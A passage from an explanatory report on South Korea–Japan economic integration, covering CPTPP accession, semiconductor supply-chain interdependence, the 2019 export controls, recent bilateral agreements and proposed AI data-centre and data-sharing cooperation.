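Lee set out that position on 26 October, at a meeting with farming, forestry and fishing representatives. *Korea unlikely to join CPTPP by 2030* (Yi, 2026) reports that Lee did not expect a final agreement before the presidential term ends in June 2030, but wanted to do the groundwork anyway. Lee called membership "unavoidable" for a country that depends on trade, according to Korea Pro's *Lee Jae Myung calls CPTPP entry unavoidable but says deal won't come* (2026). If Lee is right about the timing, the next president will have about a year and a half to reach an agreement before Sohn's first stage ends in 2031.

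Some of the delay is outside Seoul's control, because every member has to approve a newcomer. Fukagawa counts nine applicants already, including China and Taiwan. In June 2026 the members decided to open preliminary discussions with the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Indonesia, according to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, *CPTPPオンライン閣僚会合* (2026). South Korea would probably have to wait behind them, and each domestic postponement could put it further back in the queue.

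### What closer integration might be worth

The government's assessment is the nearest thing to a test of the economic case, though it covers the CPTPP and not the whole of Chey's plan. It projects these average yearly changes in South Korean production over the first 15 years of membership:

| Sector | Projected change per year |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | +6.3 to 6.7 trillion won |
| Agriculture | −710 billion won |
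| Fisheries | −81.7 billion won |
| Forestry | −60.6 billion won |

The gain in manufacturing is between seven and eight times the three losses combined. That overstates the benefit somewhat, because it measures production rather than income, and factories spend much of what they earn on parts and materials, many of them imported. The projection for GDP is more modest, a gain of 0.38 percentage points over ten years. Fukagawa cites a central bank forecast that puts South Korea's potential growth at 1.7 percent a year, so a decade of membership would add less than three months of ordinary growth, or roughly 7 or 8 billion dollars a year by the end of the decade.

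Chey's figure of a trillion isn't directly comparable to the official estimate because it covers both countries and includes savings on energy and health care, which a trade model would mostly miss. Still, the gap is so wide that lower tariffs can account for only a tiny part of what Chey promises. The rest depends on projects for which nobody has published cost estimates.

Supporters of the CPTPP point to South Korea's trade with its members, which reached 341 billion dollars in 2025. Speakers at a Federation of Korean Industries seminar in August noted that this was more than its trade with China or with the United States, according to Seoul Shinmun's *한경협 "한국·CPTPP 회원국 교역액, 3410억 달러…미중 규모 웃돌아"* (2026). But South Korea already has trade agreements with most of these countries. The main exceptions are Japan and Mexico, and a looser Asian pact, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership,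 has already lowered some tariffs between South Korea and Japan. Joining would therefore change the terms of only part of this trade, which helps explain why the projected gain is small. The speakers also argued that members get a say in rules on data, labour and the environment. This may be the stronger argument, but the benefit is hard to quantify.

Farmers and fishers have the clearest reason to object, since the government's own figures show them losing. Lee told them that people should not have to bear losses just because they are few or lack power, and that South Korea could now afford to support them. "We cannot live on semiconductors alone, but neither can we live on agriculture alone," Lee said. The promised safeguards do not exist yet, which may be why the farmers remain unconvinced.

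Some manufacturers could lose too, although the total for manufacturing doesn't show it. South Korea charges an 8 percent tariff on most imported cars and Japan charges none, so free trade in cars would make Toyotas cheaper in Seoul without making Hyundais cheaper in Tokyo. Korean makers of parts and machinery would also face strong Japanese rivals. Chey responds that the two countries no longer compete as they once did, and Fukagawa partly agrees. Chinese companies are now the tougher competitors for both countries and have already weakened older Korean industries such as petrochemicals. But Korean parts makers whose main rivals are Japanese could still lose.

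The larger goal of an economic community also faces resistance. Panellists at a September forum argued that legal systems, national balance and public feeling stood in the way of EU-style integration, according to Seoul Shinmun's *"사법체계·국가 균형 등 난제 산적…CPTPP 통해 제3국 공동진출해야"* (2026). They preferred to start with small steps, such as mutual recognition of product certificates and professional qualifications. Seoul Shinmun also reports that Jang Sang-sik, head of research at the Korea International Trade Association, made a more hopeful case for a "functional" community that lowers barriers to goods, capital, talent and data. The two positions may be close in practice, because mutual recognition is one way to lower such barriers.

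Fukagawa finds it hard to believe that South Korea and Japan could lead others towards rule-based trade while they have no bilateral trade agreement. Fukagawa expects partnerships that share risk to bring stability without directly raising growth. A deal to swap gas cargoes earns almost nothing in a normal year but may be worth a great deal when a shipping route closes, as the Strait of Hormuz did in 2026. GDP projections for a trade pact don't capture that value. For growth, Fukagawa looks to Japan's large domestic market, where startups from both countries could sell digital and low-carbon technology. Of the chambers' four requests, the one for startups fits this suggestion best.

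## How do Korea and Japan depend on each other for semiconductors and other supplies?

Japanese companies supply much of what Samsung Electronics and SK hynix need to make memory chips, and those two Korean companies make most of the world's memory. An AI processor that uses Korean memory therefore also relies on Japanese materials, even if an American company designed it and a Taiwanese company assembled it. Korea and Japan don't depend on each other in the same way for energy, because neither produces much oil or gas and both buy from the same exporters.

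### From wafer to AI processor

High-bandwidth memory chips are made from silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, make about half of the world's wafers.

In a Korean factory, a machine coats a wafer with photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically where light falls on it. A second machine projects part of the circuit pattern onto the coating. The factory washes away the unwanted photoresist, etches the pattern into the layer beneath with reactive gases, and cleans the surface with chemicals such as hydrogen fluoride. It repeats this cycle dozens of times.

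The result is a wafer of DRAM, the fast memory that holds the data a processor is working on. For ordinary memory, the factory then cuts up the wafer and packages each chip. For high-bandwidth memory, it grinds the wafer thinner than a human hair, stacks a dozen or so chips and connects them through thousands of copper-filled holes. Disco, a Tokyo company, makes most of the grinding and cutting machines. SK hynix fills the gaps between the layers with a resin that it has bought mainly from Namics, another Japanese company. But a Korean company, Hanmi Semiconductor, leads the market for the machines that bond the layers.

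A base chip at the bottom of the stack passes data between the memory and the processor. Samsung makes its own base chip for HBM4, the current generation, while TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes SK hynix's. Each connection in Samsung's HBM4 carries 11.7 gigabits a second, against at most 9.6 in the previous generation, according to Park Ji-eun's *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (2026). HBM4 also has 2,048 connections, twice as many as before. Together, these figures work out to about 3 terabytes a second for one stack, up from about 1.2.

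Most finished stacks go to Taiwan, where TSMC mounts several of them next to a processor in a single package, but 22 percent of South Korea's exports of high-bandwidth memory went to Malaysia in September 2026, as Kwon Seo-a reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (2026). This stage also depends on Japanese suppliers. Ibiden makes many of the small boards on which AI processors sit, and Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film inside those boards.

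| Step | Leading companies | Their share of world sales |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco (Japan) | About half |
| Photoresist | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and others (Japan) | About 90% |
| Machines that apply and develop photoresist | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90% |
| Grinding and cutting machines | Disco (Japan) | 70 to 80% |
| DRAM of all kinds, third quarter of 2026 | Samsung 37.8%, SK hynix 28.7% (South Korea) | 66.5% |
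| High-bandwidth memory, second quarter of 2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33% (South Korea) | 83% |

The Japanese shares are common industry estimates from recent years, so they are rougher than the Korean ones. The DRAM figures come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Park Ji-eun's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가* (2026), and the high-bandwidth memory figures come from Counterpoint Research. Micron, an American company, has most of the rest of both markets.

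Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix in high-bandwidth memory. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung earned 8.7 billion dollars from it in the third quarter and SK hynix 7.6 billion. These figures are an informed guess based on regional export statistics, since the two companies ship from different provinces. The ranking matters less to Japanese suppliers than to the two companies, because the suppliers sell to both.

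South Korea's economy now depends unusually heavily on semiconductors, which made up 48.9 percent of its exports in October 2026, compared with about a fifth in 2018, the last full year before the dispute with Japan. DRAM exports alone reached 169.7 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Kwon Seo-a's *"수출 1조달러 시대 열었지만…반도체 의존도 50% 육박"* (2026). About half of the growth in total exports came from higher prices. Still, a shortage of a Japanese chemical could now damage the Korean economy far more than in 2019.

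Trade between the two countries is much smaller. In 2024 South Korea imported about $48 billion of goods from Japan and exported about $30 billion of goods to it. South Korea has run a trade deficit with Japan every year since the two countries established relations, largely because Korean manufacturers buy Japanese parts, materials and machines to make products they sell elsewhere. A Korean company may turn a few dollars' worth of Japanese photoresist into a memory chip that it sells for far more, so the deficit isn't a sign of weakness.

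### Where the two countries compete

Chey's claim that the two economies complement each other is mostly right about memory for AI, where no Japanese company competes with SK hynix. This is partly because Japanese companies, which led the DRAM market in the 1980s, fell behind Samsung in the 1990s, and Micron bought the last large one, Elpida, in 2013. Micron still runs Elpida's factory in Hiroshima, and the Japanese government has promised it large subsidies to make advanced memory there, which would give Japan a second source of a product it would otherwise have to buy mainly from South Korea.

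The two countries compete directly in flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Samsung led this market in the third quarter of 2026, as Choi (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, and Japan's Kioxia is one of its main rivals. Worldwide revenue rose by around 400 percent in a year while the amount of memory shipped rose by only 14 percent, so the average price must have more than quadrupled. At such prices, all the competitors can prosper. The two countries' flash memory industries are also linked through ownership, since Korea's SK hynix helped finance the purchase of Kioxia from Toshiba in 2018.

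Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy state support, plans to make advanced logic chips in Hokkaido to other companies' designs. It would compete with Samsung, which already runs such a business and has struggled to win customers from TSMC. Samsung may not welcome another competitor, particularly one backed by the Japanese government.

Korean suppliers of materials and machines also compete with Japanese ones, usually from a much weaker position. In June 2011 an industry association put the Korean-made share of chip equipment at 22 percent. Equipment makers say it is still around 20 percent, according to Kwon Dong-jun's column *낮은 반도체 장비 국산화율…'공급망 위기'다* (2026). The South Korean government wants Korean suppliers to grow, but it also wants Japanese suppliers to open factories in South Korea, even closer to the same customers.

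South Korean officials gave an investment briefing in Tokyo on 27 May 2026 for more than 100 makers of materials, parts and equipment. They presented plans for a chip cluster that would draw about 700 trillion won of private investment by 2047. A researcher from a state industry institute argued that neither country could reach sufficient scale alone, so they should combine Korean mass production with Japanese materials. *Korean Manufacturing Strength Meets Japanese Technology* (Seo Hye-jin, 2026) reports that the wider event led to only three export contracts, worth 4.1 million dollars, from a matching session on robotics and power.

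Korean suppliers also want to sell in Japan, where TSMC and other companies are building up chip production on the southern island of Kyushu. In September KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, brought together 64 Korean and Japanese chip companies to help Korean suppliers enter Japanese supply chains, according to Edaily's *코트라, 한·일 반도체 64개사 연결…日 공급망 진입 지원* (2026). The two countries' industries are competitors as well as complementary, since a Japanese factory that switched to a Korean chemical would strengthen ties between the countries but take business from a Japanese supplier.

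### The export dispute of 2019

On 1 July 2019, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced tighter export controls on three materials that South Korea's chip and display makers needed. Exporters had held licences that covered repeated shipments for up to three years. From 4 July they had to apply for each contract separately, and a decision could take about 90 days. In August the Japanese cabinet decided to remove South Korea from its list of trusted destinations for sensitive goods. South Korea removed Japan from its own list in September.

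METI gave security reasons, citing a loss of trust between the two countries and weaknesses in South Korea's export controls. It denied retaliating for the Korean court rulings on wartime labour. Few South Koreans believed this, partly because Japanese politicians had mentioned the labour dispute when explaining the loss of trust.

According to the Korea International Trade Association, Japan supplied 93.7 percent of South Korea's imported fluorinated polyimide, 91.9 percent of its imported photoresist and 43.9 percent of its imported hydrogen fluoride in the first five months of 2019. These widely cited percentages do not reliably show how vulnerable each industry was.

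Fluorinated polyimide is a tough, transparent film for folding phone screens. Folding phones had barely reached the market in 2019, and their makers could use very thin glass instead. The film was therefore the least urgent problem of the three materials, even though Korea depended on Japan for a higher percentage of it than of the other two.

METI's photoresist controls covered only advanced types, chiefly those for extreme ultraviolet light, which the newest machines use to draw the finest patterns. Samsung needed this resist for its most advanced logic chips, but SK hynix did not yet use it for memory. Korea continued to import ordinary resist under the old rules.

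A shortage of hydrogen fluoride was the most immediate danger, even though Japan supplied less than half of South Korea's imports, slightly less than China did. Chip factories use it constantly, in very pure form, and it is corrosive and hard to store for long. Japanese companies such as Stella Chemifa and Morita Chemical dominated the purest grades. Factories could not simply switch to a less pure Chinese product, because traces of metal can ruin a chip.

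#### What happened to supplies and prices

Japanese customs recorded no exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in August 2019. METI issued its first licence for photoresist early that month, its first for hydrogen fluoride gas at the end of the month, and its first for the liquid form in November. Korean companies used up stocks, looked for material in other countries and tested domestic products much faster than usual. None of the large chipmakers reported a shutdown for lack of materials.

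The price of memory rose only briefly. On the spot market, where traders buy small quantities for immediate delivery, the price of a common type of DRAM rose by more than a fifth in July 2019. But the contract price, which large customers pay, fell by about a tenth that month. Chipmakers had too much unsold memory at the time, so buyers had little reason to panic. Memory is scarce in 2026, so the same announcement would probably have a much larger effect.

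Japan suffered too. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer, clothes and cars, and by September the number of Korean visitors to Japan had fallen by more than half from a year earlier. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride lost sales they have not fully recovered.

#### Substitution

In August 2019 the Korean government chose 100 materials, parts and machines for which it wanted more reliable supplies, and promised about 7.8 trillion won for research over seven years. Chipmakers also let domestic suppliers test products on their production lines, which was at least as valuable as the money. Chipmakers with a familiar supplier normally avoid such tests, because a slightly impure chemical can spoil a batch worth millions of dollars, but METI's export controls had given them a reason to take the risk.

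South Korea's efforts to replace Japanese supplies worked best for hydrogen fluoride. Soulbrain expanded its production of the high-purity liquid in early 2020, and a materials company in the SK group began mass production of the gas that June. South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell from about 67 million dollars in 2018 to about 9 million in 2020. By 2022 Japan supplied less than a tenth of South Korea's imports of the chemical.

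Photoresist was much harder to replace. Samsung obtained some from a factory in Belgium that JSR, a Japanese company, owned jointly with a Belgian research institute. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, another Japanese company, expanded production in South Korea. Both steps reduced the risk that Japanese officials could stop a shipment, but left Korean factories dependent on Japanese companies. A Korean supplier, Dongjin Semichem, developed a resist for extreme ultraviolet light that Samsung approved in 2021, but Japan still supplied roughly three quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2022.

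Nobody has a good overall measure of how well the policy worked. Edaily reported in October 2026 that the government has kept widening its list of core technologies in materials, parts and equipment but has no indicators of the country's self-sufficiency in each. Officials do watch for disruptions more closely than before. Park Yu-min (2026) notes in *공급망의 힘, 튼튼한 소부장에서* that a recent semiconductor law makes stable supplies a main task, and reports an industry complaint that nobody tracks whether the suppliers themselves are growing. A small chemical company with one large customer may survive as an emergency alternative to Japanese suppliers but never become a good alternative.

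#### How the controls ended, and what they achieved

METI had relaxed the rules for photoresist somewhat in December 2019, but the remaining controls lasted until relations improved. On 6 March 2023, Yoon Suk-yeol's government announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the wartime labourers so that the Japanese companies would not have to. Ten days later, during Yoon's visit to Tokyo, Japan said it would lift the controls on the three materials, and South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint at the World Trade Organization. South Korea put Japan back on its list of trusted destinations in April, and Japan did the same for South Korea in July.

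METI said it ended the restrictions because South Korea's export controls had improved. They may have, but the timing strongly suggests that the labour dispute played a part in both the start and the end of the restrictions.

If Japan wanted to force a change in Korean policy, it largely failed. Moon Jae-in, Korea's president in 2019, did not give way in his remaining three years in office. The settlement came from his successor, who wanted better relations for other reasons, including North Korea and the alliance with the United States.

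Interdependence did not prevent the 2019 dispute. South Korea bought about $140 million worth of the three materials from Japan in the first five months of that year, while its chip exports for the whole year exceeded $90 billion. Japan could use the materials to put pressure on South Korea because withholding them would cost Japan little in sales, while losing them would cost South Korea far more. Balanced trade between the two countries would not have removed this difference.

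Japan never imposed a full embargo, probably in part because the two countries depend on each other. An embargo would have cut Japanese suppliers off from some of their best customers and left Japanese electronics makers short of Korean memory. Or METI may never have meant to do more than send a warning. Either way, the warning led Korean companies to look for alternatives, and they kept using the good ones after the dispute ended. Today, a threat to withhold photoresist would still be serious, but a threat to withhold hydrogen fluoride would have almost no effect.

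### What the two governments have agreed

The Supply Chain Partnership Arrangement, which the two countries' trade ministers signed in Tokyo on 14 March 2026, is the closest thing to a safeguard against another such dispute. If a supply chain breaks down, either side can request an emergency meeting, which must take place within five days "unless a valid reason prevents it". According to METI's fact sheet *Japan–Republic of Korea Supply Chain Partnership Arrangement* (2026), each side will notify the other of signs of trouble "if necessary", and both will "endeavor to minimize" unnecessary restrictions on trade. Either side can comment on a restriction and request consultations about it.

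These terms would have helped only a little in 2019. METI announced its controls three days before they took effect, so they could have been in force before the emergency meeting. METI would also have argued that the controls were necessary. Still, the terms would have given Korean officials a right to a meeting when the two ministries could barely agree on what to call their talks.

The fact sheet lists critical minerals, liquefied natural gas (LNG) and problems such as excess industrial capacity, but does not mention semiconductors. For minerals, the two countries may jointly seek other sources and invest in them. Officials began regular talks on minerals in February 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea and Japan Join Hands to Stabilize Critical Mineral Supply Chains*. Mineral supplies do affect the chip industry. Chinese export controls have left Korean makers of laser equipment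 for chip factories short of parts that contain germanium, Kwon Dong-jun reported on 1 December. But METI does not name China in the fact sheet, and neither ministry has announced a joint mine or stockpile.

#### From summit to summit

The leaders' meetings of 2025 and 2026 moved from broad themes towards energy. At their August 2025 summit, Lee Jae Myung and Ishiba named hydrogen, ammonia and AI as areas for cooperation, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2025). Lee met Ishiba again in Busan in September and first met Takaichi in Gyeongju at the end of October.

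According to the office's *Japan-ROK Summit Meeting (Summary)* (2026), Lee and Takaichi told their ministries in Nara on 13 January 2026 to deepen discussions on the economy and economic security, and discussed supply chains at some length. The March arrangement followed two months later.

By the time the leaders met in Andong on 19 May, the crisis in the Middle East had made energy the urgent subject. They agreed to start an oil and gas initiative, with one part covering stockpiles and other protection for the wider region and the other covering supplies to each other, according to the office's summary. METI and its Korean counterpart set out the details the same day in a *Joint Press Release on the Enhancement of Cooperation on Energy Security* (2026). The two ministries would "jointly explore" swaps of crude oil and petroleum products, encourage companies to talk about emergencies, and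 discuss refraining from unnecessary export restrictions.

Export restrictions on fuel would affect the two countries more evenly than restrictions on chip materials. South Korea's large refineries export petrol, diesel and jet fuel to Japan and other countries. In a shortage, a Korean government might want to keep the fuel at home, and Japan would then be the country asking for an exception.

Cooperation has gone furthest in gas. Japan is the world's second-largest importer of LNG and South Korea the third, so in a crisis they bid against each other for the same cargoes. Korea Gas Corporation and JERA signed a memorandum in March on making better use of their supplies, including through swaps. In a swap, if one company's cargo is late, the other can hand over one of its own and take a replacement later. A memorandum usually leaves quantities and prices to later contracts, but this one at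 least commits two companies that own gas to working on a specific problem.

In Manila on 17 November, Lee and Takaichi called their countries important partners in supply chains and energy security and promised closer cooperation. The Korean presidential office identified no projects or timetable, according to EconoTimes. Published accounts rely mostly on that office. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, an online newspaper, could not open the Japanese foreign ministry's record, so it could not confirm how Japan describes the agreement.

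Lee raised "difficult issues" that could hold the relationship back at the Manila meeting, but did not say publicly which ones. He also told Takaichi that the two peoples' views of each other were perhaps the best they had ever been, as Yi (2026) reports in *Lee, Takaichi address upcoming US-China-Russia talks*. In a survey published in August, 54.3 percent of South Koreans had a favourable view of Japan, the highest since the survey began in 2013. Only 35.3 percent of Japanese had a favourable view of South Korea, though that was up 10.5 points from 2025.

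#### The economic security dialogue

The economic security dialogue is the only official channel reported to deal with chips by name. At the September round, Kim Sung-yeol of South Korea's presidential office and Takeshi Soda of Japan's National Security Secretariat compared policies and discussed possible cooperation. The Korea Times reports no agreement from the meeting. The next round is due in 2027.

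Such a dialogue can still be useful. In 2019 METI complained that the two countries had not held proper talks on export controls for years. Officials who meet regularly can at least learn of a planned restriction before it is announced, if the other side chooses to tell them. But a dialogue that meets about once a year is no help in an emergency, and the public cannot check what the officials told each other.

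| Measure | Date | What is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Currency swap | Signed 1 December 2026 | 10 billion dollars, until November 2029 |
| Supply Chain Partnership Arrangement | Signed 14 March 2026 | Emergency meeting within five days; other duties are loosely worded |
| LNG memorandum between JERA and Korea Gas Corporation | Signed 14 March 2026 | Two companies will cooperate, including on swaps |
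| Economic security dialogue | Fifth round, 1 September 2026 | Another round in 2027 |
| Mutual supply of oil and petroleum products | Announced 19 May 2026 | The ministries will explore it |
| Manila agreement on supply chains and energy | 17 November 2026 | No projects or timetable |

The two governments agreed in March to create a high-level dialogue on industry and trade policy, according to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea and Japan Launch Industrial and Trade Policy Dialogue*, but in May the ministries still described its launch as a future step.

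The currency swap is the firmest of these measures, though it doesn't involve chips. It lets either central bank borrow dollars from the other in exchange for its own currency if dollars run short. The two central banks signed the extension the day after the lawmakers adopted their resolution, but the finance ministers had agreed to it in October, so the resolution did not cause the extension. The swap is worth 10 billion dollars, only about 2 percent of South Korea's foreign reserves. It has also been vulnerable to politics. The Korea Times' *Seoul, Tokyo formally sign 3-year extension of $10 bil. currency swap deal* (2026) traces its growth from 2 billion dollars in 2001 to 70 billion in 2011. Relations then soured, the countries let it shrink, and it lapsed in 2015. They revived it in 2023, the year Japan lifted the export controls.

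### Samsung's laboratory in Yokohama

The most substantial recent chip project is Samsung's Advanced Package Lab in Yokohama, which the company set up in 2023 and officially opened on 8 September 2026. Samsung is spending 40 billion yen (254 million dollars) on it over five years from 2024 and wants more than 100 researchers there by 2027, according to Park Ji-eun's *삼성전자, 日 요코하마에 첨단 패키징 R&D 거점* (2026).

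The laboratory works on advanced packaging, the stage at which a manufacturer joins memory and processors into one unit. Improving performance by shrinking transistors is getting harder, so chipmakers gain more from connecting chips closely. Closer connections place heavy demands on materials. For example, layers expand by different amounts as they heat up, and a slight bonding error can break thousands of contacts. Park Ji-eun explains in *이재용, 일본서 찾는 'AI 초격차'…승부처는 첨단 패키징* (2026) that the adhesives, boards and bonding machines therefore have to improve along with the chips.

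Samsung chose Yokohama to be near the Japanese companies that make these things. Researchers there can develop a material with its supplier and test whether it would work in mass production before Samsung uses it in its factories. Samsung's packaging researchers in South Korea work on different problems. Samsung plans to extend the Yokohama work to wafer bonding, which joins whole wafers directly, and to glass boards, which stay flatter than the usual plastic ones.

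In December 2023, Japan's government offered Samsung a subsidy of up to 20 billion yen for this work, half the planned cost. The subsidy would help Samsung develop new chip materials with Japanese suppliers, four years after Japan restricted its access to such materials. Samsung cites Japan's support for chips and AI among its reasons for choosing the country, as Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung chairman highlights chip packaging, visits Japanese unit*.

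The laboratory's five-year budget is small for Samsung, equal to roughly eight hours of DRAM sales. Samsung's DRAM business took in 72.8 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, or about 790 million a day. A research laboratory can be useful on a smaller budget than a factory, but Samsung could close this one without losing much if relations worsened again.

Samsung has shown other signs of interest in Japan. Five of its most senior executives, including the heads of its chip and consumer electronics businesses, reportedly flew to Tokyo on 13 October while the chairman, Lee Jae-yong, was there (Wang, 2026, *Samsung's chip and device chiefs head to Tokyo during Lee's visit*). On 1 November Lee inspected the laboratory and promised to keep hiring researchers.

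### The upper-house members' visit to Seoul

Politicians have also taken an interest in the partnership. Six days after the laboratory opened, members of Japan's House of Councillors visiting Seoul had lunch with Samsung executives, and Lee Jae-yong joined them unannounced. The guests included Tetsuro Fukuyama, the chamber's vice-president, and Daisaku Hiraki of Komeito, a centrist party. Members of the Democratic Party for the People and the nationalist party Sanseito also attended, as did the Japanese ambassador, according to Park Ji-eun.

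Most public information about the lunch comes from Hiraki's social media posts. Hiraki asked about the outlook for chips in the AI boom, Samsung's strategy, possible cooperation with Japan and how to train and recruit engineers. He wrote that he asked his questions from an analyst's point of view and that Lee Jae-yong answered seriously, as Lee Ho-gil (2026) reports in *이재용 삼성전자 회장, 日 참의원 대표단 회동…반도체·AI 협력 논의*. The visitors announced no agreement at the lunch or at their other business meetings, and the published programme lists no tour of a chip factory.

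According to the House of Councillors, the two sides agreed in talks with the Assembly's deputy speaker that politicians should not interrupt the good relations between their countries, and that lawmakers should visit each other more often. Kim Seung-hyun (2026) reports in *조정식 의장, 日 참의원 의장 만나 의회 교류 논의...삼성전자 APL 방문도* that Cho Jeong-sik, the Assembly's speaker, visited the Yokohama laboratory during the November trip to Japan. Cho also met Korean companies that operate in Japan to discuss how to make their work there easier.

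## What could cooperation on AI consist of?

Officials, companies and researchers have proposed many kinds of AI cooperation between South Korea and Japan, from linked data centres to shared factory data and care robots. Few had funding by late 2026. The main exceptions are a data centre that SK Group plans to build in Japan and an investment fund organised by the Japanese telecoms company NTT, and both rely heavily on American technology.

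### What the governments have begun

The two governments have mostly just held talks on AI. Lee Jae Myung and Ishiba named it as a field for cooperation in August 2025, a joint committee on science and technology took it up that November, and the two foreign ministries held their first working-level meeting on AI in Tokyo on 5 February 2026. *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Republic of Korea, 2026) reports that the officials compared national policies and discussed physical AI. They also discussed cooperating in the UN, the OECD and the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international principles for AI developers that Japan launched as chair of the G7 in 2023, and agreed to meet regularly. Each side sent a division director, who can prepare an agreement but can't promise a budget.

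It is unclear how much the leaders have pushed AI since then. According to *第16回 東京-ソウル・フォーラム* (Nakasone Peace Institute, 2026), Park Tae-ho, who chairs a Korean think tank, told a forum in Seoul that the leaders had agreed at their January 2026 summit in Nara to cooperate closely on AI, among other fields. But the Prime Minister's Office of Japan doesn't mention AI in its published summaries of the January and May summits. Park may still be right, because summaries can leave things out, but these were detailed enough to mention organised fraud.

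Regional officials have also met. On 23 October, South Korea's industry ministry and a regional bureau of METI held a meeting in Daegu for four Korean regions and three prefectures on Japan's west coast, through a channel that dates from 2000. Park Jin-a of the news site NewsTomato reports that about 150 people attended. A Korean company presented a smart factory that uses self-driving robots, and a Korean technology centre discussed joint research on carbon-fibre composites with a Japanese machine maker and a university in Kanazawa. Most of the AI proposals don't name specific partners like these.

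### Computing power and data centres

SK's project is the largest. Chey told the *Nikkei* in June 2026 that SK plans to open an "AI factory", a data centre designed for training and running AI models, in Japan in 2028 or 2029. It would combine SK hynix memory with processors from the American company Nvidia and sell computing power to Japanese companies. *SK Group to Build Next-Generation AI Data Center in Japan* (Seo, 2026) reports that SK was talking to possible Japanese partners and looking for a site with enough land and power. SK did not disclose the cost.

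The facility would reportedly need about a gigawatt of power. If it ran constantly, it would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year, a little under 1 percent of Japan's electricity. By industry estimates, a gigawatt of AI computing costs around 50 billion dollars, most of it for chips. SK would probably build in stages and bring in other investors. It has not chosen a site and could still change its plans.

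The plan also has a political problem in South Korea, where the government wants large technology companies to invest in the regions outside Seoul. In the same interview, Chey called Japan a strong candidate for a future memory factory. A day earlier, he had told reporters that SK hynix might have to build overseas if it could not expand in Korea. *SK to build AI data center in Japan* (Nam, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Kim Min-seok replied publicly that people should ask how to make expansion possible in Korea. Kim was objecting only to chip factories abroad, but a gigawatt data centre in Japan could attract the same complaint.

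SK is also building in South Korea. SK Telecom and Amazon Web Services are due to open a data centre in Ulsan in the second half of 2027, and Chey said in September that the centre's planned expansion was nearing 900 megawatts, as Lee Gyu-lee reports in *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (2026). The South Korean government has set up an alliance with companies to coordinate 18.4 gigawatts of AI data centres in the country, according to w.media's *South Korea launches public-private AI data center alliance* (2026). The Japanese site would be much smaller than that total, even at full size.

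#### The IOWN AI Fund

NTT, SK Group, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom, the Development Bank of Japan and the investor Young Sohn announced the IOWN AI Fund on 10 June. IOWN is NTT's plan for networks and computers that carry data as light for more of its journey, to save the power used in converting light into electrical signals and back. If it works, a company could spread its computing over several medium-sized data centres instead of one huge one. The fund is meant to invest in the components and software this would need.

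An SK official called the fund the first tangible result of Chey's economic solidarity, as Kim Hyun-ah reports in *Choi Tae-won's Korea-Japan Economic Alliance Takes Shape with SKT-NTT 'Aion Fund'* (2026). NTT's release, *Establishment of the "IOWN AI Fund" to Bring Global Innovation Together* (2026), is more cautious. NTT expected the fund to reach about 500 million dollars but described the list of investors, which includes Samsung and SK hynix, as preliminary. The fund is to invest mainly in North American startups, with Asia and Europe second, so a Korean or Japanese startup might get nothing from it. The two countries' companies would be pooling money mostly to buy into American technology, which may well be a sensible investment but is an odd first result for a Korean-Japanese economic community.

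#### An "AI infrastructure alliance"

The most ambitious idea is to link Korean and Japanese data centres by fast undersea cable so that they could act as one. A participant proposed it at the April 2026 workshop that Fukagawa describes. The same disaster is unlikely to hit both countries, because Japan faces earthquakes and tsunamis while South Korea faces North Korean hackers and the risk of war. The proposal also included a joint cybersecurity hub, a common response to economic pressure from other countries, and small nuclear reactors for power. A task force of officials and companies would run the project.

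Computers in Korea could serve as a backup for Japanese companies. A bank in Osaka, for example, could keep a current copy of its data and AI models near Daegu and switch to it after an earthquake. Somebody would have to pay for the Korean machines while they sat idle or did less urgent work, and the bank would need legal permission to keep customers' data abroad.

Workshop participants asked about delays if the hub were in South Korea. Seoul and Tokyo are about 1,150 kilometres apart, and light in a glass fibre covers that distance in about 6 milliseconds. Cables take detours and equipment adds delay, so a round trip takes perhaps 30 milliseconds. Chatbot users would not notice this delay, but it is too long for controlling a fast robot arm. Splitting the training of one model between the two countries would also be hard, because the processors have to exchange results constantly. The reactors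 are further in the future, since neither country has a commercial one of this kind in operation.

### Data and language models

Chey has argued for sharing data since at least July 2025, when he told a business forum in Gyeongju that Korean and Japanese manufacturers should share theirs to keep up with China, according to Asia Business Daily's *To Compete With Chinese AI, We Must Share Data With Japan*. Ryu's (2026) *최태원 회장 "한·일 6조달러 경제권"…무여권 왕래·AI 데이터 공유 제안* reports that the idea came up again in Sendai in August 2026. Sharing could help because a model that predicts machine failures needs many examples of them, and one company may have only a few dozen. Asia Business Daily's *Supply Chain Reorganization and China's Rise Threaten Manufacturing* reports that Japanese factories hold precise records going back decades, while Korean companies have adopted AI faster.

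Manufacturers may refuse to share data on how a factory reaches a low defect rate, since it may be the factory's most valuable secret and the company in the other country may be a competitor. In January 2026, the Korea International Trade Association and the Japanese executives' group Keizai Doyukai called for a narrower exchange between the two countries of "refined datasets", which have already been cleaned and checked for legal problems, Financial News reported. Companies could also train a shared model without exchanging raw data. Each would train a copy on its own records and send back only the changes to the model, though these changes can sometimes reveal something about the data.

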